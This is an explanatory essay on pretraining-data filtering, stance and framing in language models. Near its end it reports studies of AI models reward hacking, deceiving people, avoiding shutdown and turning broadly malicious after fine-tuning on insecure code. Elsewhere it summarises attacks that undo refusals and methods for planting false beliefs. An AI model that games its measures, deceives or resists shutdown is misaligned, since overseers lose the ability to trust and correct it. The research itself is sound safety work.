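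People can't label millions of tokens by hand, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often describe in a phrase. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the features with medical descriptions, and 600 remained after quality checks. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual. Neighbouring tokens also counted if any medical feature was active on them, so that the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

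They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute on these labels. It combines a model that processes text left to right with one that processes it right to left, because the words on both sides determine whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. On web pages, its F1 against the autoencoder's labels was 0.894. A similar classifier for whole documents, trained on labels from Claude, reached 0.941.

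The researchers removed tokens either by masking their loss or by also replacing them with a placeholder, so that the model never processes the original word. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about medicine from the context. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

To compare units, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters and varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, where a high loss shows that the model knows little, and on biology papers, where they wanted a low loss. At the same loss on medicine, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering, so it preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep.

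The distribution of medical words explains the advantage. About 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than 10% medical, and the remaining 40% contained some medical tokens but no more than 10%. A document filter must either remove that last group, losing mostly harmless text, or keep it and let the medical tokens through. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical.

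The gap grew with the size of the model. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown, defined as

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

where $C_f$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C_b$ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The slowdown was more than 7,000 for token replacement and about 30 for document filtering. In other words, the model trained with replacement predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation.

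These ratios measure how well a model predicts medical papers, and other tests show a smaller gap. After either kind of filtering, the models scored close to chance on two medical exams, although token filtering lowered scores further on one. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology. In free answers to common health questions, the models with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and document filtering had a weaker effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

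Replacement was also harder to undo. An attacker who retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text needed about twice as many tokens to reverse masking as to reverse document filtering, and nearly nine times as many to reverse replacement. (Replacement also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, but that need not carry over to toxic text.)

### Whether a token can have a stance

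All of Rathi and Radford's labels mark topic. "Catheter" counts as medical in a textbook, a malpractice judgment and a protest leaflet, so their results support filtering a subject more precisely, not separating endorsement from discussion. They also note that filtering text for toxicity still leaves "toxic" tokens in the training data, in contexts that aren't toxic.

A classifier may be able to assign stance to tokens even though "driven" means the same in the pamphlet and the rebuttal. "Virus" has no fixed topic, but a classifier can still label it by using the words on both sides. Similarly, a classifier could give "They should be driven out of the village" one label after "The pamphlet lies when it says" and another on its own. Stance is harder to label than topic because the relevant words can be much farther away. A few neighbouring words usually reveal a topic, while stance may depend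 on a foreword or on how a novel ends, well outside the 1,024 tokens that Rathi and Radford's classifier can process.

A developer also has to decide whose stance each token's label should record. If a page quotes a pamphleteer's claim and then gives a neighbour's answer rebutting it, the label can follow either the speaker or the document. If it follows the speaker, the quotation is labelled endorsement and the rest of the page opposition. The developer can then mask only the quotation, so the model is trained to write the answer but not the claim. If the label follows the document, every token is labelled opposition, including the pamphleteer's words. The model is then trained on the claim as well, in the hope that it learns from the answer how to treat the claim.

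Masking has an advantage over replacement for counter-speech because the masked claim remains available as context for the reply. Replacement worked best against medical knowledge because the model never saw the words, but it may be a poor method here. It leaves a rebuttal without the claim it answers, just as a filter does when it deletes the claim. Sentence-level control tokens are another option, and they leave both the claim and the reply in the loss.

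Some texts endorse harm even though no particular tokens express the endorsement. Masking the sentence about bread in the friendly letter would leave just a wish for quiet, and the newsletter that lists only the families' thefts has no single sentence that should be masked. The smallest unit of these texts that can be labelled correctly is the whole document, or even the whole site.

Training a classifier for token-level stance would also require reliable labels. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier trained by giving every token the label of its sentence or document was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on fine-grained labels. This works because medical words are much more common in medical documents. Pamphlets and rebuttals share much of their vocabulary, so with document labels the same words would be marked as endorsing the expulsion in one place and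 opposing it in another. The classifier would have to learn the difference entirely from context.

When the researchers randomly flipped their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a lower threshold and larger models, with some loss of general performance. A stance classifier would probably start with noisier labels, because annotators agree less about stance than about whether a word is medical, judging by the low agreement on counter-speech in the Reddit data.

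Researchers could get some token labels without annotators. Plays, interviews and court transcripts name each speaker, so one judgment about a speaker's stance applies to everything that speaker says. A classifier trained on the Jersild transcript and others like it could then be tested on prose without speaker labels.

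## What a model loses when discussion of harm is filtered out

Until scorers can judge stance reliably, a developer who filters for endorsement will also delete some rebuttals, news reports and clinic leaflets. How much this matters depends on what a model would have learned from them. Suppose a developer deletes every page about the village expulsion. The trained model could lose:

- knowledge, so that it can't say who had to leave the village or why, and may invent an answer;
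- the ability to recognise harm, so that it takes the pamphlet or the friendly letter for ordinary local politics;
- the ability to respond well, so that it writes a new pamphlet on request, or refuses to help a teacher explain the old one.

A model can lose one of these and keep the others. It may label hateful text correctly and still write it when a user asks. It may also know nothing about the village and politely decline every question about it. An experiment that measures only one of the three losses is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

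### Toxicity filters before 2025

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre, Gregory Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on text from different periods and sources, with different filters. Strict toxicity filtering produced models that generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. The filtered models also did worse on most kinds of question answering, perhaps partly because they had less text to learn from. When the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead, the models became better at identifying toxicity. A developer might therefore want different training text for a moderation tool than for a polite writing assistant.

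Two papers from 2021 found that models lost knowledge of how people write. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues trained models on filtered versions of C4. Filtering lowered the models' toxicity on automatic measures but made them worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Some of the detoxified models' output still received high toxicity scores, but human raters often disagreed with those scores, so part of the remaining measured toxicity was the scorer's error.

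In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Albert Xu, Eshaan Pathak and colleagues tried several ways of making OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on text that a classifier had rated harmless. Detoxification worsened the model's predictions more for African American English and texts that mention minority groups than for English typical of white writers. The researchers attributed this to toxicity datasets that lead classifiers to associate these groups' language with abuse.

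These models are small and old, and Xu and colleagues did not filter pretraining data. But this kind of loss requires only a scorer that flags one group's writing more often than another's, as C4's word list did with African American English.

### A corpus of the safest documents

Maini and colleagues tested how well models respond to harmful requests after a much stricter filter. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They trained one model on all of this text and another only on documents that scored 0 on their scale from 0 to 5. They trained three more on the documents that scored 0 plus new text. The first of these also got rewritten versions of the documents that scored 1 to 3. The second got all of that and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and the third also got moral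 lessons based on those dialogues.

They then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and tested them after the further training on school mathematics, which weakens such refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with afterward (the paper's "attack success rate") and its average score on nine general benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | Benchmark average |
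|---|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The model trained only on the safest documents was the least safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model which has never encountered unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the filter also removed most warnings, court reports and arguments about why something is wrong, because their rubric raises a document's score for even a brief mention of a crime. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model was less safe because it hadn't seen propaganda or because it hadn't seen the replies to it.

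The rise of five percentage points is also small enough that the experiment needs repeating. If the test had 500 requests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, before allowing for differences between two training runs on the same data.

The improvements in the lower rows are larger but harder to interpret, because each stage added text as well as changing its framing, and a small language model wrote all the new text in the tidy style of an assistant. To isolate the effect of framing, the researchers would have needed a model trained on the original documents that scored 1 to 3, in the same quantity as the rewritten ones. The model trained on all documents isn't a substitute, since its data also included those that scored 4 and 5. A control trained on harmless pages rewritten by the same language model would also help show how much of the gain comes from the rewriting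 style.

The refusal dialogues raise a different problem. They give the model practice in exactly the behaviour that the test measures, so the fall to 25.1% shows that practice helps, and says little about what the filter had taken away. The moral lessons came last, after the refusals on which they were based. Maini and colleagues credit them with the biggest gain, but they lowered the rate by 5.1 points and the refusals by 8.5. Either might have had a different effect if the researchers had added it first. (Harmfulness tags reduced the rate further, to about 8%.)

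Maini and colleagues also warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual coverage, but their benchmarks show little sign of one. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 35.2% to 34.6% with only the safest documents, and was lowest, at 33.0%, after the researchers added the rewritten ones. These benchmarks may be too general to detect the loss, since a model can lose most of what it knows about lynchings or fraud with little change in its score on a general quiz.

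A model should answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Maini and colleagues tested 300 such questions and found that the model trained with all their safety data was at least as helpful as the standard one, although their introduction mentions unnecessary refusals as a modest drawback. They don't report this result for the model trained only on the safest documents, so the test doesn't show whether filtering alone makes a model refuse such questions.

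O'Brien and colleagues later attacked two of these 1.7-billion-parameter models, a standard one and one trained on filtered data. When they trained both further on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model resisted only slightly better. It was substantially more vulnerable than the standard model to prompts that begin with several examples of an assistant complying. The researchers caution that results for such small models may not extend to large ones. Although these attacks differ from school mathematics, they still gave no sign that the filter had made refusals durable.

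### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added toxic text to a corpus. Their idea starts from how a model represents concepts. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts to represent than it has numbers available, so many directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

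$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is the same as one of them. If toxicity has the same direction as anger in general, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from writing about anger.

Li and colleagues first tried a miniature model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, where the average entanglement can't fall below about 0.43. One group of four patterns was rare in the training data. As the researchers made these patterns more common, their entanglement dropped toward that of the others. The researchers inferred that a filter that makes toxic text rare could leave a model with a concept of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts.

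They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed set of some 20 billion tokens of C4, to which they added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan. They trained two models for each mixture. Up to a share of 20%, more 4chan text made the models' writing more toxic. But the models also became steadily better at recognising toxic statements in ToxiGen, and a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly raised their general knowledge scores.

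To test whether the model's concept of toxicity had become clearer, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each of its 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. When 4chan text made up 25% of the corpus, the classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate at separating toxic from harmless statements. This average gain is small, but the number of heads with highly accurate classifiers grew more noticeably, and the next step uses only the best 30 heads.

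In that step, called steering, a program shifts the activity of the chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows how toxic Perspective API rated the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means steering did more damage to the model's general abilities.

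| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model with 4chan text is more toxic on both sets. With steering, it can become much less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, with similar damage to the model, though how much less depends on the prompts. On ToxiGen prompts, weak steering of the 4chan model gives toxicity 12 points lower than medium steering of the C4-only model, and does less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web text, these two settings give almost equal toxicity, as do the stronger settings.

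The benefit extended beyond steering to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After this training, the model with 10% 4chan text in its training data scored 27.45 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, compared with 38.86 for the C4 model. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the difference was less than two points. The benefit of steering shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

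They also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the model with 4chan text. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Without steering, the attack worked at least 80% of the time on both models.

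Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim to a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data, partly because it had no control for the added text itself. The 4chan posts brought slang, argument and a conversational style as well as toxicity, and an equal quantity of polite forum posts might have produced some of the same gains. The experiment also used Perspective API both to define toxicity and to score the results, so a model could do well by avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic. If the estimates in *Towards Safer Pretraining* are about right, the starting corpus, C4, was also less clean than the researchers assumed. FineWeb, with nearly twice C4's share of toxic pages, might already contain enough toxic text for a model to form a concept of toxicity.

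The finding also concerns toxic text rather than discussion of it. Much of 4chan's politics board consists of insults, so the experiment can't show whether a million pages of history, journalism and counter-speech would teach a model to recognise hatred equally well and leave it less hateful before steering than the 4chan data did. If so, a developer could get the benefit without training on insults. The question matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering and use the more toxic model.

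### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Developers who filter out information about weapons want the model to lose knowledge. The question for them is whether it also loses anything else.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without their filter for biology relevant to bioweapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on such biology. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on that exam, so they kept only 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43.6% of these right and the model with the weaker filter got 33.9%, where guessing gives 25%. On a general knowledge exam, the model with the weaker filter scored 44.7% and the unfiltered model 45.7%. The filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one on three tests of common sense and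 reading.

The filtered model seems to have done worse because it lacked the facts rather than because it had seen fewer exams on the subject. When the researchers trained both models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points, so the gap remained. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered model knew less than the unfiltered one.

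The filtered models lost stored facts but not the ability to understand text about the subject. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked about it, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer might want this ability in a model for trusted scientists but not in one that anyone can connect to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead the model with rewritten papers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce versions with false details and mixed them into the last stage of training. This did not suppress the knowledge any further, and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when it was wrong, helped the models guess. Rewritten documents in general carry a similar risk, since a model can learn from features of a text that the rewriter did not think to change.

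In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much, because the models kept most of their general performance after filtering removed nearly a tenth of their training documents. This is good evidence about performance on general exams, but weaker evidence about how well the models can discuss the filtered subject, because none of the exams tests whether a model can explain an argument about biosecurity or help a journalist understand an outbreak.

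Chen and colleagues had no success with their two-step filter for information about weapons of mass destruction, but a single classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples worked better. They avoided one weakness in the experiment with the safest documents by drawing on a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of examples. The filtered model scored 30.8% on questions about such weapons and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Measured from the 25% that guessing gives, the filter removed a third of what the model had known:

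$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

At this threshold, the filtered model did not score significantly lower on general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary chemistry and biology. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the filtered one. But even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to lose, and the results might differ for a larger model. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could learn to refuse.

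### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as the subject to remove. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer ordinary requests normally but refuse common health questions in one sentence. Then they asked the models new questions of both kinds, repeating the training with three random seeds.

A model trained to refuse health questions can learn to refuse everything, or to refuse only the questions it has practised on. The unfiltered model refused some of the new health questions. The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused twice as many, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with the loss on medical tokens masked refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents did worst, because it refused ordinary requests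 almost as often as health questions.

The result for replacement seems to contradict the idea that a model must learn about a harm to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect that a question contains words that were very rare in its training data. Toxic text can't be detected this way, because all the words in the village pamphlet are still familiar to a model trained without toxic documents.

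A test of this explanation used simple classifiers fitted to the models' internal activity. The filtered models could separate medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as models got larger. But the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, two fields within the subject that had been filtered out.

A model that treats all medicine as unfamiliar can decline every health question, but a developer couldn't easily teach it to explain how vaccines work while refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen. Good responses about hatred, fraud or self-harm nearly always depend on similar distinctions within the subject. For example, the model should help a teacher discuss a hateful pamphlet and refuse to help someone write one, even though both people use the same words.

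### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more ways than their conclusions suggest.

| Experiment | Change to the training text | Largest model (parameters) | Test of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Removed every document scoring above 0, then added new text | 1.7 billion | Harmful requests after training on mathematics |
| Li and colleagues | Added 4chan posts | About 1 billion | Toxicity of continuations, and attacks with 200 requests |
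| O'Brien and colleagues | Removed documents on biology relevant to bioweapons | 6.9 billion | None on their own models |
| Chen and colleagues | Removed documents on weapons of mass destruction | Described as medium | None |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical documents or tokens | 1.8 billion | New health questions after refusal training |

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that the conflict comes down to their distinction between knowledge and propensities. A filter can remove most of the few documents that teach precise facts, but a model can learn a tendency to insult people from ordinary language. This fits the results of the weapons filters and the poor performance of the model trained on the safest documents.

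The way an experiment counts failures widens the gap. A model does harm as soon as it tries to comply with a toxic request, because even a clumsy insult can hurt. But a model that tries to answer a question about pathogens without knowing any biology produces nonsense, like Rathi and Radford's model that blamed botulism on peer pressure. A filter can therefore make a model safer on one subject without making it less willing to comply, and a test that counts willingness would not detect the improvement.

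Timing may matter too. Maini and colleagues measured refusals after further training had weakened them, whereas Rathi and Radford measured them without further training. If Rathi and Radford's filtered models had been trained further on school mathematics, they might have stopped refusing health questions, or they might have retained their refusals better than the unfiltered model. Neither experiment shows which, but testing this would take little work because the trained models already exist.

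The unit of filtering, whether documents or tokens, may also help explain why the two papers conflict. Rathi and Radford's document filter left many medical words in the documents it passed, so the model trained on them had partial knowledge of medicine, and refusal training generalised badly. Maini and colleagues also removed whole documents. If partial knowledge makes refusals hard to learn, then part of the conflict comes from the unit of filtering rather than from the difference between medicine and toxicity. Filtering toxic tokens instead of toxic documents would help to separate these explanations, but it would first require labelling toxic tokens without marking every quotation in a rebuttal.

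Model size is the hardest difference to assess. The experiments that found harm from filtering used models with fewer than two billion parameters. The largest model here showed little damage, but a different kind of text was filtered from its training data. Larger models might need fewer examples to form a clear concept of toxicity, so the problem would shrink as models grow. They might also learn more toxic behaviour from the little toxic text that a filter misses. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes, so their results can't show a trend.

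Even if researchers settled all this, they would still not know what a model gains from discussion of harm, because these experiments removed it together with propaganda or did not vary it. To test this directly, researchers would label the topical and toxic pages in one corpus and train four models: one on everything, one without the toxic pages, one without the topical pages, and one without either. Harmless text would replace the removed pages, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so that all four models trained on the same amount. They would test each model's knowledge, recognition of harm and responses, both before and after further training on harmless text.

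If the model trained without topical pages did worse than the model trained without toxic ones, filters that remove pages because of their subject would be doing more damage than the propaganda they miss. If the two did equally well, careful scoring would need another justification, such as concern about whose writing the filter deletes.

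## Whether a model learns a document's stance or only its content

Keeping the neighbour's rebuttal in a corpus makes sense only if a model learns something from the rebuttal that it wouldn't learn from the quoted pamphlet. Otherwise the rebuttal has the same effect on the model as a second copy of the pamphlet, and a scorer that can tell the two apart is useless.

### What the training loss does with a rebuttal

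Divide the neighbour's page into an introduction $F$ ("The pamphlet makes one demand"), the quoted claim $C$ and her answer $R$. Before averaging over tokens, the training loss on her page is a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(F) - \log P(C \mid F) - \log P(R \mid F, C)$$

The middle term falls as the model makes the claim more probable. It doesn't depend on her answer, which comes later, so it would be the same if she had gone on to applaud the pamphlet. A page that quotes the claim and then objects to it therefore trains the model on the claim's words just as a page of praise with the same opening would. Only the last term differs, and it trains the model on how to continue once somebody has made the claim.

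The middle term includes the introduction, but the model may not use it much. Training can lower that term by making the claim more probable either after "The pamphlet makes one demand" or everywhere. Both changes work equally well on this page, and a network that uses the same weights in every context may easily do some of both.

Other pages can make the first change more likely. If the corpus also contains council minutes and letters from the families, a model that predicted the claim everywhere would predict those pages badly. Models clearly learn many distinctions of this kind, since they predict different sentences in a sermon and a football report. But this happens only if the framing varies and helps to predict what follows. If every page about the village had the same introduction, a model could ignore it without making worse predictions.

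Research on negation gives another reason for doubt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeat the original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question is negated. When asked what is not the capital of Spain, a model may still answer "Madrid". They also found that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer, and fail if the suppression is too weak. They tested how models answer questions, not how they learn from documents, but their results show that a word that reverses a sentence's meaning can have little effect on a prediction.

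### False facts with a disclaimer

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model comes to believe a false fact from documents. One of their 24 false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 and used the mixture to continue training Llama 3.3 70B, which could already follow instructions.

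The trained models often treated the false fact as knowledge. They relied on it when writing code for a smart oven, and they defended it over four turns against another model that argued it was wrong. The method worked less well for "egregious" facts, the paper's term for those that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

The researchers then added disclaimers. In one version, every document began with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, a longer note also identified which parts were false. Both disclaimers weakened the models' belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false.

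One explanation, based on the loss, is that every document on the subject had the same disclaimer and the ordinary web pages gave the model little reason to connect the false fact with that disclaimer. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to use their understanding during training or understood that the documents were false and absorbed the claims anyway.

This result counts against keeping propaganda and putting a warning at the top, as the makers of Celadon do with some historical texts. A line identifying Defoe's pamphlet as satire might also affect a model less than it would a human reader. The result is weaker evidence about rebuttals, because the documents with disclaimers argued for the false fact at length, while the neighbour argues against the pamphlet throughout.

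One kind of framing did block the belief. The researchers put an instruction before each training conversation that described the false world, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was real. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suspect that training changed how the model plays a role but not what it says in its own voice. The same effect might protect a model from villains' lines in novels, but the instruction was less effective at the top of documents, the category that novels belong to.

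The apparent authority of a source had little effect on the model's belief when Slocum and colleagues had Claude replace the invented people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or remove them altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

An earlier experiment suggested that models do take account of sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached one tag to statements from a reliable source and another to statements from an unreliable one. After learning which was which, the model absorbed new statements more fully if they had the reliable tag. The researchers conclude that models learn to recognise and absorb examples that help to predict other examples. The two results may be compatible,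 because a tag with a consistent record is a much clearer signal than a university's name. A developer can create such a record for a tag, but hardly for the many ways writers express disapproval.

### Corrections

Real misinformation is a less artificial test. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions, or neutral text. They repeated each condition three times and asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

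| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 assertions in the first row. The model seems to have learned little or nothing of the false story from the corrected posts, since the difference between three answers and one could easily be chance.

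A correction changes the claim as well as the attitude to it. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording about arrests produced the false assertion even with the correct number, 24. A model that learned only content would do the same. To isolate stance, researchers would have to keep the false sentence word for word in both versions and change only the text around it.

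Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, trained on the false claims themselves. They fine-tuned four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary questions and answers mixed with false claims that fact-checkers had investigated, which made up about 5% of the examples. Each false claim was explicitly labelled as false and came with a correction. On 200 new false claims, the models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. A version trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics, so part of what it learned depended on the subject.

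These models evidently didn't come to believe the claims in general, but the method differs from training on rebuttals. The models are trained to respond to a claim with a correction, which is close to keeping the last term of the loss and dropping the middle one. A model could also score well on the rejection test by rejecting claims indiscriminately. The models' accuracy rose by 12 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which is evidence against this. However, Raza and colleagues leave a systematic study of unnecessary refusals to future work.

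### Documents about the model itself

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's behaviour changes with what documents claim about it. They studied reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success without doing what the user wants. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as never reward hacking and the other as often doing so. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and related keywords are about equally common in both, so a blocklist would treat them alike.

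The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The table gives the percentage of responses in which a classifier found reward hacking, and the percentage in which the model's private notes included reasoning about getting a high reward.

| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude never cheats | After documents in which Claude often cheats |
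|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

The documents therefore moved the behaviour in the direction of what they claimed, with exceptions among the smaller models. The second-largest in the series did not cheat more after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and the smallest did not cheat less after training on the opposite set, perhaps because it had trouble staying on task. Reasoning about reward increased after the favourable documents, which suggests that the topic itself had some effect. Hu and colleagues trace the increase to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to get a high reward.

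The two sets differ in how they describe Claude's behaviour, which is separate from whether their authors approve of it. A filter that removes endorsements of harm would keep a worried researcher's article reporting that Claude often games its tests. But the article makes the same kind of factual claim as the second set, so training on it could increase the behaviour it criticises.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a similar idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One model trained on unfiltered text and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that depicted AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and in the other's it chose an aligned one. The models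 then answered questions that offered one action of each kind. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The stories about misaligned AI had a small effect, which disappeared on the questions without matching documents. Since each question had two options, 51% is about what guessing would give, so the model trained on these stories had not acquired a clear preference for bad behaviour. The depictions of good behaviour had a much larger effect, including on questions whose scenarios the documents didn't cover. These depictions also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, which may have helped.

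The experiment varied the behaviour of the AI characters but not the stance taken towards it, so it can't show whether a story that condemns a deceptive AI is safer than one that admires it. The filter can't show this either, because its first stage removed general discussion of AI whatever the stance, and its second stage looked for negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL 9000. The lower rate of misaligned choices after filtering could come from removing the horror stories, the research papers that warn about such behaviour, or both.

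These differences partly survived later training, in which all four models learned to follow instructions and prefer safe answers. When the prompt then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model that had trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan text. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, realistic later training removed nearly all the increase in the most serious behaviours, such as deception, but left some smaller effects on cheating and flattery.

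### The same code for a different purpose

The clearest evidence that framing matters comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without saying it was insecure. The resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. In a control, users asked for similar insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the resulting model showed almost no broad misalignment.

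In terms of the loss, the researchers kept $C$ the same and changed $F$, and the result changed greatly. This seems to conflict with the finding that disclaimers had no effect on models. But Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the content, while Betley and colleagues tested what it had inferred from the content about the kind of assistant it was. When a teacher requests insecure code, providing it is ordinary and no longer suggests malice. Framing might therefore change what a harmful passage implies about its writer even if the model learns the passage either way.

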